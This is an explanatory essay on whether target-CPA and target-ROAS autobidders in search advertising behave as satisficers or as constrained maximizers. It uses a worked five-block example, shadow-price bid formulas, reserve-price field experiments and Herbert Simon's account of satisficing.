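# Target-CPA and target-ROAS bidders: satisficers or constrained maximizers?

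## What a target-CPA or target-ROAS bidder is told to do

Target CPA (cost per acquisition) and target ROAS (return on ad spend) are settings that advertisers use to steer automated bidding on platforms such as Google Ads and Microsoft Advertising. The advertiser sets a target for either the average cost of each sale or sign-up (CPA) or the average sales revenue per dollar of advertising (ROAS). Software then chooses a bid in each auction to keep the average near the target. These bidders are a good test case for the distinction in the theory of choice between agents that stop once they have enough and agents that get as much as they can within limits.

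### Auctions, conversions and bids

When someone enters a query in a search engine, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to show an ad beside the results. An advertiser's bid is usually the most it will pay for a click. A higher bid wins more auctions and better positions, but the extra clicks tend to cost more. A busy campaign can enter thousands of auctions a day, too many for anyone to set each bid by hand, so most advertisers use an autobidder, software that sets the bid in each auction for them. According to Google, most new advertisers choose automated bidding.

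Advertisers pay for clicks but want conversions, which are actions they count, such as a sale, a sign-up or an app download. A campaign's CPA is its total spending divided by its number of conversions. If clicks cost 50 cents each and one in twenty leads to a sale, the CPA is $10. ROAS is the total value of the conversions divided by total spending. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of an online shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for every $1 of advertising, a target of 500%. An advertiser gets more for its money when CPA is lower or ROAS is higher, so it makes the target stricter by lowering a CPA target or raising a ROAS target.

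To set a bid, the autobidder predicts how likely a click is to convert, using the campaign's history and signals such as device, location and time of day. It bids more for clicks that are more likely to convert. Under target ROAS, it also predicts how much a conversion will be worth, so it bids high on a search that looks likely to end in a large order. A short formula turns these predictions into bids.

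### An objective and two constraints

Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says the strategy sets bids "to get as many conversions or customer actions as possible", and the advertiser sets the target average cost. Some conversions may cost more than the target and some less, but Google tries to keep the average cost per conversion equal to it. In Google's example of a $10 target, the software tries to get as many conversions as it can within the budget at an average of $10 each.

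This instruction has parts that need separate names. An objective is the quantity that an agent tries to make as large, or as small, as possible; here it is the number of conversions. A constraint is a condition that a choice must meet, whatever its score on the objective. The target-CPA bidder has two of these, the budget and the average cost. Write N for the number of conversions, S for total spending, B for the budget and T for the target. On the most natural reading the task is then:

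make N as large as possible, subject to S ≤ B and S/N ≤ T.

For target ROAS, write V for the total value of the conversions and R for the target:

make V as large as possible, subject to S ≤ B and V/S ≥ R.

Google sometimes uses the same vocabulary. Its *About Smart Bidding using value-based bidding for Search and Shopping* presents Target ROAS as a way to generate as much value as possible within the daily budget under an efficiency "constraint". It recommends a related strategy, Maximize conversion value, to advertisers who want as much value as possible within the budget "without any constraints", although the budget is itself a constraint.

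In practice the cost condition is less strict than the inequality. Google says only that it will try to meet the target, and notes that the actual CPA also depends on rival bidders, changes to the advertiser's website and conversion rates that differ from the prediction. The condition also applies to an average over time, so a single sale that costs $25 does not violate it. Microsoft's *Budget and Bid Strategies*, a guide for programmers, defines the target as a 30-day average, and Google advises advertisers to judge results over 30 days that include at least 30 conversions.

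Maximize conversions has no cost condition. The advertiser sets only a budget, and the software aims to spend all of it on as many conversions as possible. Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* warns that an advertiser who has been spending much less than the budget could see spending rise significantly after switching. Google regards these campaigns as "limited by budget" by design. The auctions determine their average cost per conversion.

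### Five blocks of conversions

An invented campaign shows how the two strategies differ. Suppose an advertiser can get up to 500 conversions from the auctions in some period. They come in five blocks of 100, and every conversion within a block costs the same. Real autobidders face a smoother range of prices and have to estimate them, but the blocks keep the arithmetic easy.

| Block | Cost per conversion | Conversions so far | Spending so far | Average cost so far |
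|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 100 | $400 | $4.00 |
| B | $8 | 200 | $1,200 | $6.00 |
| C | $12 | 300 | $2,400 | $8.00 |
| D | $16 | 400 | $4,000 | $10.00 |
| E | $24 | 500 | $6,400 | $12.80 |

A bidder with a target CPA of $10 and a budget of $10,000 buys only blocks A to D, which make 400 conversions for $4,000, an average of exactly $10. Buying any part of block E would push the average above the target, so the bidder leaves the remaining $6,000 unspent.

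A constraint binds when it stops the agent from doing better on its objective; otherwise it is slack. In this case the target binds, because a higher one would let the bidder reach block E, and the budget is slack, because a bigger one would change nothing. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* similarly distinguishes "budget-constrained" campaigns from "target constrained" ones. Google's *MaximizeConversionValue*, written for programmers, adds that a high ROAS target may prevent the strategy from spending the full budget.

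If Maximize conversions bids without a target, a budget of $2,400 buys blocks A to C, at an average of $8 a conversion. A budget of $4,000 buys the same 400 conversions as the target bidder, so the results don't show which strategy was used. With $6,400, Maximize conversions also buys block E, at $24 a conversion, which raises the average to $12.80. The target bidder still stops after block D on that budget.

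A target-CPA bidder can also run out of budget before its average CPA reaches the target. With a $10 target and only $2,400 to spend, it should buy blocks A to C under the inequalities above, at an average of $8, so the budget is binding and the target is slack. Some of Google's budget-limited campaigns beat their targets in this way until August 2026. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* explains that the company then began to move such campaigns towards the target.

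### Average cost and marginal cost

The target limits only the average cost per conversion. The 400 conversions in blocks A to D cost $10 on average, though none of them costs exactly $10. Marginal cost, the cost of the next conversion, is $16 while the bidder is working through block D, and the first conversion it declines would cost $24. Compared with buying 100 conversions at $10 each, block A saves $600 and block B saves $200, while block C costs an extra $200 and block D an extra $600. The bidder spends the savings from A and B on the more expensive conversions in C and D, and stops when those savings are used up.

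If the bidder were instead barred from paying more than $10 for any single conversion, it would stop after block B, with 200 conversions at an average of $6.

The gap affects an advertiser's profit. Suppose each conversion is worth $10 to the business. The 200 conversions in blocks A and B then earn a profit of $800. Blocks C and D cost $800 more than they bring in, so all 400 conversions together earn no profit. An advertiser who sets the target at the value of a conversion has therefore asked for the largest volume that does not lose money, rather than the largest profit.

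Advertisers can find the marginal cost per conversion by changing the target. Lowering it from $10 to $8 drops block D, so the campaign gets 100 fewer conversions and spends $1,600 less, a saving of $16 for each conversion given up. In *How to make target adjustments with Search Smart Bidding*, Google recommends simulators that allow a similar calculation, since they estimate how many conversions the ads might have received at other targets. Google also cautions that a CPA target set too low makes the advertiser forgo clicks that could have led to conversions. When Google launched Maximize conversions, it asked advertisers the marginal question directly in *Maximize conversions with Smart Bidding*: where would they spend their "next dollar" to get their next customer?

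If every conversion in the same example is a $50 sale, blocks A to D bring in $20,000 on $4,000 of spending, a ROAS of 500%. A 500% ROAS target therefore leads to the same purchases as a $10 CPA target. The two settings differ only when some conversions are worth more than others.

### What the platforms call it

Both companies have renamed these strategies while saying that the bidding stayed the same. In *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* (2021), Google made target CPA an optional setting in Maximize conversions, and target ROAS an optional setting in Maximize conversion value. It reported no impact on bidding behaviour.

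Microsoft followed on 4 August 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Target CPA and Target ROAS Going Away On August 4th* (2025) reported that new campaigns could no longer select Target CPA or Target ROAS as separate strategies, and that the targets became optional goals inside the two "maximize" strategies. Navah Hopkins, Microsoft's liaison to advertisers, wrote that nothing functional was changing. PPC Land noted that existing campaigns kept their old settings, as did portfolio strategies, which apply one strategy across several campaigns. By March 2026 the arrangement applied to advertisers worldwide, and Microsoft's *Negative keywords for PMax and other product news for March 2026* (2026) described it as another way to express the same optimization goals.

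Google then reversed this change, relabelling "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA" as "Target CPA" from June 2026 and doing the same for Target ROAS. Google's *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns* calls this "purely a visual change" and states that campaigns work exactly the same way under either label. The older label suggests maximizing under a constraint, while the newer one suggests reaching a set level. If Google is right that the underlying software was identical, the label doesn't show whether the bidder is a satisficer or a constrained maximizer.

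In a post for developers on 16 June, Google (2026) explained the new labels as a way to separate "volume-focused" from "target-focused" goals, and stated that bidding behaviour remains exactly as it was. That seems inconsistent with another sentence in the post, which says that campaigns with a target will concentrate on achieving it, rather than maximize volume by lowering bids when the budget runs short. Google was probably describing the August change there, which it had announced a day earlier according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026). That article treats the relabelling as cosmetic and the August change as a separate matter.

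The descriptions differ in whether the software should get as many conversions as possible subject to the target or just reach the target, and this difference matters more than the labels. Microsoft's *Automated bidding designed to meet your goals* promises as many conversions as possible "within your target" CPA, which makes the target an upper limit. This fits a remark by Hopkins that Microsoft can let campaigns do better than their targets whether or not the budget limits them, reported in 2026 in Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Advertising removes Max CPC from new standalone bidding campaigns*. But Microsoft tells programmers that the software sets bids to bring the advertiser to the target average, and its description of Target CPA there doesn't mention getting as many conversions as possible. Google's help pages contain both ideas. Their description of Target CPA says the software gets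 as many conversions as possible, with the average equal to the target. Their description of Maximize conversions says a target strategy is meant to achieve the average, "rather than spending your full budget to maximize conversions".

### Enough, or a limit on getting more?

In the five-block campaign, the target bidder stops at 400 conversions, although another 100 are available and $6,000 is left in the budget. Block A alone meets the cost condition, with 100 conversions at $4 each, yet the bidder buys 300 more at rising prices. A constrained maximizer, which takes the highest value of its objective among the choices that meet its constraints, would do the same, and would stop after block D only because the condition rules out the rest. Stopping there can also look like the behaviour of a satisficer, an agent that accepts an option once it is good enough and seeks nothing better. The question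 is whether the target marks a point at which the bidder has enough or only restricts how it gets more.

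## How the bidder maximizes under a cost limit

In research on automated bidding, the target is a constraint on how the bidder gets its conversions. In the standard model, every extra conversion is a gain, however many the bidder already has. A bidder that follows this model pays more than its target for some conversions and responds to a price rise differently from a business that maximizes profit.

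### The standard problem

*Autobidding with Constraints* (Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta, 2019) sets out the model. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) credits it with the first formal statement of the autobidding problem. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes the same task as Google's help pages do, with the target as an upper limit on average cost.

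To write the task out auction by auction, treat each one as the sale of a single click. For auction j, let pⱼ be the price at which the bidder could win, and qⱼ the predicted probability that the click leads to a conversion. Let xⱼ be 1 if the bidder buys the click and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then:

maximize Σ qⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ T × Σ qⱼxⱼ

and, if the advertiser has set a budget, also Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B.

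The bidder maximizes the expected number of conversions, so twenty clicks that each have a 5% chance of converting count as one conversion, whether or not a sale follows. Multiplying both sides of the cost condition S/N ≤ T by N gives S ≤ T × N. Every term is then a sum over auctions, so the bidder faces a linear program, which is a well-understood type of problem. Aggarwal and colleagues also simplify the market by assuming that the bidder knows every price and probability in advance and that rival bids are fixed.

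Researchers at several companies still start from this problem. Liaw and Zhu, at Google, use it without a budget. *TUGB* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) states it with a budget and a target CPA for JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that now runs the paper's bidder across its search advertising. *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *Auto-bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-free Adaptation* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), both from the Alibaba group, use the same two limits. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), written for the video platform Kuaishou, caps the cost per unit of conversion value, which amounts to a ROAS target. Google's researchers use the same model as the others, though these papers don't document the software Google sells to advertisers.

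### From the problem to a bid

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. A bidder therefore wins any click whose price is below its bid, and bidding higher doesn't raise the price of a click it would have won anyway. The bidder only has to work out the highest price at which a click is still worth buying.

The cost condition works like an allowance. Each expected conversion adds T dollars and each purchase subtracts its price, so a click with conversion probability q and price p changes the allowance by qT − p. With a $10 target, a click that converts 5% of the time adds 50 cents. If it costs 30 cents, the bidder has 20 cents left to spend on other clicks. If it costs 80 cents, the bidder has to cover the extra 30 cents with savings from other clicks.

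A constraint's shadow price is how much more of its objective an agent would get if the constraint were loosened by one unit. For the bidder's cost condition, the shadow price, written λ, is the number of extra conversions the bidder could get with one more dollar of allowance.

Using up a dollar of allowance on one click costs the bidder λ conversions somewhere else, and saving a dollar gains it λ conversions. The click is therefore worth buying when

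q + λ(qT − p) ≥ 0.

The first term is the conversion that the click itself may bring. The second is the number of conversions gained or lost elsewhere because of what the click does to the allowance. Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

p ≤ q × (T + 1/λ).

The right-hand side is the highest price worth paying, so it is also the best bid:

bid = q × (T + 1/λ).

Aggarwal and colleagues derive this formula using linear programming duality, which assigns a shadow price to each constraint. They show that if the auction is truthful, bids based on the right shadow prices win the same clicks as the best possible selection. In a truthful auction, such as a second-price auction for a single item, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it.

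The first part of the bid, qT, is the price at which a click uses as much allowance as it brings in. Liaw and Zhu assume that no target-CPA bidder bids below qT in a second-price auction, because a lower bid can only lose clicks that cost less than the target per conversion. The second part, q/λ, raises the bid above qT, so as long as the target binds, the bidder will pay more than the target for its most expensive conversions.

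The formula fails in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. A higher bid wins more clicks but also raises the price of every click won, so the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of q. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. The payment rule changes how a bidder should bid, but the bidder's objective and limits can stay the same.

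### Why cheap conversions pay for dear ones

The campaign with five blocks of 100 conversions shows how much the bidder can buy with the allowance. The target is again $10, and the budget is large enough not to limit spending.

| Block | Cost per conversion | Change in allowance per conversion | Conversions per dollar of allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | +$6 | uses none |
| B | $8 | +$2 | uses none |
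| C | $12 | −$2 | 1/2 |
| D | $16 | −$6 | 1/6 |
| E | $24 | −$14 | 1/14 |

As before, the $800 saved on blocks A and B pays for blocks C and D, and the bidder stops at 400 conversions. It buys C first because C yields half a conversion per dollar of allowance, compared with a sixth for D.

The bidder would have to spend one more dollar of allowance on block E. A conversion there costs $24 and adds $10 to the allowance, so it needs another $14 from elsewhere. The extra dollar therefore buys 1/14 of a conversion, which makes λ equal to 1/14. The formula then gives a bid of $10 + $14 = $24 per expected conversion, the price of block E, or $1.20 for a click with a 5% chance of converting.

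This answer is less exact than it looks because prices jump from one block to the next. Any bid above $16 and below $24 buys only blocks A to D. If the bidder's allowance fell by $1, it would lose 1/6 of a conversion from block D, and setting λ to 1/6 gives a bid of $16. The two calculations give the same bid when prices rise smoothly.

Raising the target by a dollar also adds much more than a dollar to the allowance, because the increase applies to every conversion. With 400 conversions, raising the target by 10 cents adds $40, which buys almost three more conversions from block E.

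The bidder can bid far above its target with other numbers too. Suppose the cost of the next conversion rises in a straight line from zero, so that the hundredth costs twice as much as the fiftieth. The average cost is half the cost of the last conversion. A bidder with a $10 target keeps buying until the last conversion costs $20, so it bids twice its target.

*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two auctions. An advertiser with a target of 4 can buy one conversion at a price of 5 and another at 1. If it bids its target, it wins only the cheaper one. If it bids more than 5, it wins both at an average of 3, which is within the target. The paper uses this example to show that even if an auction gives advertisers no reason to misreport their targets in any single round, it can give them a reason to do so over a whole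 campaign.

The bidder uses savings on cheap conversions to buy expensive ones because its objective counts only conversions. A conversion at $16 counts as much as one at $4. If the bidder saves $6 on a conversion in block A, leaving the advertiser with a lower average cost adds nothing to the objective, so the bidder puts the $6 toward the best conversions still for sale.

### Budgets and order values

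A budget adds a second shadow price, β, the number of extra conversions that one more dollar of budget would bring. Every purchase now uses up budget as well as allowance, so a click is worth buying when

q + λ(qT − p) − βp ≥ 0,

and the best bid becomes

bid = q × (1 + λT)/(λ + β).

If the budget is slack, β is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the target is slack, λ is zero and the bid is q/β. In the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, τ first stands for value per dollar of cost and later, in the bid formula, for cost per unit of value.

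With the $2,400 budget from the earlier example, the $10 target is slack and the bidder stops after block C. One more dollar of budget would buy 1/16 of a conversion from block D, so the bid is $16 per expected conversion. With only $400, the bidder can afford block A alone. One more dollar would then buy 1/8 of a conversion from block B, so the bid is $8. A tight budget can therefore push bids below the target, which a cost limit alone never does.

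The two shadow prices still produce a single multiplier on the conversion probability. Wu, Deng and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the objective and the cost limit count the same thing, such as conversions. A higher multiplier buys more but raises both total spending and average cost, so the bidder can look for the highest multiplier that stays within both limits. With a $2,400 budget, the bidder could bid $16 per expected conversion without exceeding the budget and $24 without exceeding the target, so it bids $16. Golrezaei, Jaillet and colleagues, in *Bidding and Pricing in Budget and ROI Constrained Markets*, also find that a buyer with both kinds of limit does best, in hindsight, with a threshold rule.

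For target ROAS, replace the conversion probability with the expected conversion value, w, which is the probability of a sale times the predicted size of the order. A ROAS target of R lets the bidder spend 1/R dollars for each dollar of value. The bid is

bid = w × (1/R + 1/λ),

where λ now counts the dollars of conversion value that one more dollar of allowance would bring. With a budget, the bid is w × (1 + λ/R)/(λ + β).

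If every sale in the five blocks is worth $50, a ROAS target of 500% allows 20 cents of spending per dollar of value. One more dollar of allowance buys 1/14 of a sale, or about $3.57 of value, so 1/λ is 28 cents. The bidder adds this to the 20 cents and offers 48 cents per dollar of expected value. That is $24 for a $50 sale, the same as under the $10 CPA target.

The two bidders bid differently for another shopper who is just as likely to buy but would place a $200 order. For a click with a 5% chance of a sale, the target-ROAS bidder now bids $4.80. The target-CPA bidder still bids $1.20, because it values every sale equally.

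When all conversions have the same value, Li and colleagues convert a return on investment (ROI) target into a CPA target by dividing the value of a conversion by one plus the ROI. ROI subtracts the cost from the value before dividing by the cost, so a ROAS of 500% is an ROI of 400%. For a $50 conversion, the matching CPA target is $50 divided by 5, or $10.

### When the limit is slack and there is no budget

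Suppose the advertiser raises the target to $15 and sets no budget. The bidder buys all five blocks, getting 500 conversions for $6,400, an average of $12.80 each. It has $1,100 of allowance left, but another dollar would bring no extra conversions, so λ is zero and 1/λ has no finite value. In a second-price auction, any bid above $24 per expected conversion gives the same result.

If ten more conversions are available at $100 each, the bidder buys them too. It then has 510 conversions for $7,400, an average of about $14.51, which is still under the $15 target. The advertiser has paid $100 each for the last ten conversions, and the bidder would have paid more for them if necessary.

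If a bidder has no budget and its cost limit is slack, it has therefore run out of conversions to buy. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that either the budget or the cost limit will often bind for bidders of this type, except where more spending can't bring more value. According to Wu, Deng and colleagues, the best strategies likewise use the full budget and keep the cost close to its target.

Extreme bids are risky in real auctions because a rival in the same position could push the price up to almost anything. Engineers often add safeguards, such as the lower and upper bounds on bids in the Kuaishou system that Wu, Bai and colleagues describe. The upper bound limits what the bidder pays in a single auction, but not how many conversions it tries to get.

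### Finding the multiplier

Real bidders don't know future prices, so they can't calculate λ exactly. They estimate it from past data and correct it as results come in. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple method by Balseiro and Gur for an advertiser whose only constraint is a budget. The software divides the budget by the expected number of auctions to get an average spend per auction. If it spends faster than that, it raises the shadow price of the budget, which lowers its next bids, and it does the opposite if it spends more slowly.

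Feng and colleagues later developed a version for bidders that maximize value under both a budget and a return limit. According to the same survey, its shortfall from the best possible result grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. It may also break the return limit, by an amount that grows only slightly faster. Both errors become negligible per auction in a long campaign, since the square root of a million, for example, is only a thousand. A refined version keeps strictly to both limits.

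Some platforms run separate controllers for the budget and the cost limit. Aggarwal and colleagues report that applying the two in sequence without coordination can produce poor results and violate the limits, while a small amount of coordination recovers most of the loss.

Newer systems do this with machine learning. Yuan and colleagues give a closed-form formula for the best bid, but note that changing traffic and competition make its multipliers impractical to calculate directly. Instead, they train a model on JD.com's past campaigns, then improve it in simulated auctions. Because the model might learn to exploit errors in a simulator, they use several and give lower scores to plans when the simulators disagree.

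PRO-Bid, the Alibaba system by Wu, Deng and colleagues, chooses a new multiplier at each step of a campaign. It tracks how much money it may still spend and how much value it must still obtain. With a $4,000 budget and a $10 target, it would start with $4,000 to spend and 400 conversions to obtain. If it overspends early, the remaining money falls faster than the remaining conversions, and it bids more cautiously.

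Kuaishou's bidder has three layers that work on different time scales. A large language model reviews the campaign every hour and sets the bid bounds and the pace of spending. Every two minutes, a second program chooses among several ready-made bidding methods, and the chosen method sets the individual bids. Wu, Bai and colleagues write that all three layers help solve the same constrained problem that the paper starts from, although the training rewards, like those in the other systems, include penalties in place of strict limits.

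### A profit maximizer in the same market

Economists usually assume instead that a bidder maximizes profit, the value of its conversions minus their cost. If each conversion is worth v dollars, this bidder buys a click whenever the price p is less than the expected value qv, so in a second-price auction it bids qv. It doesn't use savings from one click to buy another for more than qv, because those savings are already part of its profit.

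When a conversion is worth $10, the profit maximizer bids $10 per expected conversion and stops after blocks A and B. It keeps the $800 profit that a bidder with a $10 target would use up on blocks C and D.

A platform might still prefer to offer targets. Aggarwal and colleagues note that maximizing profit requires advertisers to put a monetary value on their conversions, which many find difficult.

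The two kinds of bidder can also behave identically. A profit-maximizing advertiser that values a conversion at anything between $16 and $24 buys blocks A to D, just like the bidder with a $10 target. At given prices, a target-CPA bidder acts like a profit maximizer with a conversion value of T + 1/λ. But λ depends on the market, so this value changes when prices do, even though more expensive advertising doesn't in itself change what a sale is worth to the business.

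A profit maximizer can use a target-CPA bidder by choosing the right target. The advertiser whose conversions are worth $10 could set the target at $6, the average cost of blocks A and B, and get the 200 conversions it wants. This works only while prices hold. If block A rises from $4 to $7, no conversions are available at or below $6, so the bidder buys nothing. Buying both blocks would still earn a $500 profit, but the advertiser would have to notice the change and raise its target to $7.50.

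Li and colleagues prove that if the platform doesn't know what a conversion is worth to the advertiser, only a trivial mechanism gives profit-maximizing advertisers no reason to misreport their targets.

A business can also maximize profit and have a cost limit. In the formula that Li and colleagues give for this case, the bid is

bid = q × (v + mT)/(1 + m),

where m plays the part of the shadow price of the limit. This is a weighted average of the conversion's value and the target. With a slack limit, m is zero and the advertiser bids the full value. A binding limit pulls the bid down towards the target. Either way, the advertiser never pays more for a conversion than the conversion is worth, whereas a bidder that simply maximizes conversions may do so whenever its limit allows.

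### An experiment with reserve prices

A reserve price is the lowest price a seller will accept. In a second-price auction with a reserve, the winner pays the runner-up's bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. Classical auction theory predicts that a profit maximizer won't change its bid when the reserve goes up, because the item is still worth the same to it. It may pay more or lose the auction, however.

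A bidder with a binding cost limit should react differently. Suppose the seller introduces a reserve of $7 per expected conversion. This raises the cost of block A only, because the other blocks already cost more than $7. Blocks A and B now add $500 to the allowance instead of $800. Block C still uses $200 of it, and the remaining $300 covers only half of block D. The bidder gets 350 conversions for $3,500. One more dollar of allowance would now buy 1/6 of a conversion from block D, so the bid falls from $24 to $16 per expected conversion.

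| Bidder | Bid before | Conversions before | Bid after | Conversions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 target CPA | $24 | 400 | $16 | 350 |
| Profit maximizer, conversion worth $10 | $10 | 200 | $10 | 200 |
| Profit maximizer, conversion worth $20 | $20 | 400 | $20 | 400 |
| $2,400 budget, no target | $16 | 300 | $12 | 275 |

The target-CPA bidder and the profit maximizer with a $20 conversion made the same purchases before the reserve, and the price rise separates them.

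Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme (2018), in *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, looked for this pattern in data from a field experiment on AdX, Google's advertising exchange. The experiment randomized reserve prices so that the effect of the reserve on bids could be separated from the effect of more desirable ad space. Contrary to the classical prediction, "a significant set of buyers" lowered their bids when reserves went up. The paper showed that a minimum return on investment would explain this behaviour.

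The finding supports the idea that some buyers had a cost limit, but it doesn't show what they were maximizing. A business that values a conversion at $20 and insists on an average cost of at most $10 would also cut its bid, from $20 to $16, and get 350 conversions. A budget can have a similar effect, as the last row of the table shows. Lower bids are therefore evidence of a binding limit, whether the buyer wants conversions or profit.

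The experiment also predates Google's exchange adopting first-price auctions, although Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme published the paper in 2021. It covered buyers on an exchange, who may have used many kinds of bidding software, so it doesn't directly test Google's target-CPA bidder.

By contrast, in another field experiment, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, Choi and Mela (2018) found that bids changed with reserve prices as they would if some advertisers had to win a minimum number of impressions (showings of an ad). Such an advertiser has to bid more when a higher reserve threatens to leave it short. Choi and Mela estimated that 19% of advertisers faced a binding minimum when there was no reserve, and that it raised their bids by about 20%. As reserves rose, the share of advertisers grew to 32% and the increase in bids to 25%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve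 Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, also found evidence of a minimum.

Both results can be right, since buyers with different limits should respond differently to the same price rise. An advertiser that needs a fixed number of impressions pays more to get them, while one with a cost limit accepts fewer conversions when its savings shrink.

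## What satisficing means, and which senses fit

A satisficer accepts a good-enough level and seeks nothing better. One could argue that a target-CPA bidder fits this definition. The advertiser sets a cost that is good enough, say $10 a conversion, and the bidder doesn't try to bring the average below that, even when it easily could.

Both premises look right when the target binds, as it does in the five-block campaign. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "satisficer" means. Economists and engineers use the word in several senses, and the bidder fits only some of them.

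### Searching until an option is good enough

The idea of satisficing comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which choice is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in situations of any complexity, and he proposed simpler procedures that they might use.

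His main simplification is to replace a full scale of values with a pass mark, called the aspiration level, a term from psychology. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. An outcome s has the value V(s) = 1 if it reaches the aspiration level and 0 if it doesn't. When offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first one with a value of 1.

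Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a 1956 article about an organism that keeps itself alive despite very limited mental abilities, according to *Satisficing*, a research survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022). Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's later description of that article. In that description, the organism has several needs that share no common scale, and natural selection requires only that it be fit enough to outlast its competitors.

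Artinger and colleagues summarize the basic rule in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
3. If nothing meets it within a fixed period, change the level and search again.

Artinger and Gigerenzer studied dealers in an online used-car market and reported that nearly all of them set prices this way. A dealer starts with a high price, holds it for a fixed time, and then lowers it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells.

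A target-CPA bidder resembles the house seller in that auctions arrive one after another and it has an acceptance price for each click, q × (T + 1/λ). But the seller stops after selling one house, whereas the bidder buys every acceptable click. Its acceptance price per expected conversion also exceeds the target. With a $10 target, it pays up to $24 per expected conversion, because that cut-off brings in the most conversions.

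The two can also react to a bad market in opposite ways. Simon suggested that aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so a disappointed seller accepts less. In the earlier example, a $7 reserve price made block A more expensive, and the bidder became stricter, lowering its highest acceptable price from $24 to $16.

The search rule could apply to whole bidding policies instead of single clicks. Suppose the software first tries a bid of $5 per expected conversion and wins block A at an average of $4. That meets the $10 target, so under the search rule it would stop there. The actual bidder keeps raising its bid as long as the average stays within the target, because it looks for the highest acceptable multiplier rather than the first.

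Simon made the same distinction using linear programming, the type of problem the bidder faces. A feasible plan meets all the given inequalities, and an optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. He proposed replacing the maximization with one more inequality, which requires the pay-off to exceed a given amount, and accepting any feasible plan. To turn the bidder into this kind of satisficer, an engineer would replace "maximize N" with a condition such as N ≥ 250. Blocks A and B and half of block C would meet it, with 250 conversions for $1,800, an average of $7.20 each. The advertiser's settings contain no such minimum, and the bidder's instruction is still to maximize N.

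Simon's satisficer is easier to recognize in the person who sets the target. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a puzzle from his early fieldwork in Milwaukee. Two city agencies that ran the playgrounds together kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have balanced the marginal return on one against the marginal return on the other, but nobody could measure those returns. Simon argued that people in this position judge their decisions against nearer goals that they can measure.

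An advertiser who can't say what a conversion is worth may do the same. She sets a target of $10 because it has worked before, and raises it to $12 when too few sales come in. The target is her aspiration level, which she adjusts as in step 3, but the software uses it as a constraint in a maximization problem. Unlike the Milwaukee managers, the software can equalize the marginal cost of a conversion across all auctions, which it does by using the same multiplier in each one.

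### Accepting any policy that reaches the threshold

Many economists keep the aspiration level but leave out the search. In this version, the agent knows its options and divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A bidding policy x with average cost c(x) is acceptable under target T if c(x) ≤ T. A pure threshold chooser takes any acceptable policy and has no preference among them.

With a $10 target, the five-block campaign offers plenty of acceptable purchases.

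| Purchase | Conversions | Average cost | Acceptable on cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversion from block A | 1 | $4.00 | Yes |
| Block A | 100 | $4.00 | Yes |
| Blocks A and B | 200 | $6.00 | Yes |
| Blocks A to C | 300 | $8.00 | Yes |
| Blocks A to D | 400 | $10.00 | Yes |
| Blocks A to E | 500 | $12.80 | No |

A bidder that only satisficed on cost could buy a single conversion for $4 and stop. It could even buy nothing, because zero spending satisfies S ≤ T × N when N is zero. The target-CPA bidder always chooses the 400 conversions. The short argument therefore shows that the bidder satisfices on cost, since any average up to $10 is good enough, but not that it satisfices on conversions, since it keeps seeking more as long as its limits allow.

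The premise that the bidder seeks no lower cost is true only of the final average. The bidder still looks for cheap conversions, because the savings pay for more conversions overall.

The argument would also apply to bidders that nobody calls satisficers. For example, when Maximize conversions runs with a $2,400 budget and no target, the advertiser has set a good-enough level of spending, and the bidder makes no effort to spend less. By the same reasoning, it satisfices on spending, and any maximizer with a limit satisfices on whatever quantity is limited.

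Maximizing something isn't enough to make the bidder a maximizer, because a threshold chooser also maximizes a score of 1 for acceptable options and 0 for the rest. Artinger and colleagues mention a 1968 model by Borch in which the decision maker tries only to minimize the chance of bankruptcy. This amounts to maximizing such a score. A more useful test is whether the score stops rising. Simon faced the objection that a rational seller prefers $25,000 for the house to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. He replied in part that a pass mark can be a fair approximation when extra money adds less and less satisfaction. The bidder's score doesn't flatten in this way, because the four-hundredth conversion adds as much as the first.

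A single purchase can't separate the two kinds of agent, because a threshold chooser might also happen to pick blocks A to D. A change in behaviour may not separate them either. Simon quoted the economist Gary Becker's observation that under many decision rules, including irrational ones, people buy less of a good when its price rises, because the price changes what they can afford. Targets have a similar effect. Suppose a bidder buys the cheapest blocks first and stops after a random number of blocks, possibly zero, that keeps its average cost within the target. It gets 150 conversions on average with an $8 target and 200 with a $10 target, while the real bidder goes from 300 to 400. Both buy more when the target loosens, but only the maximizer always buys up to the limit.

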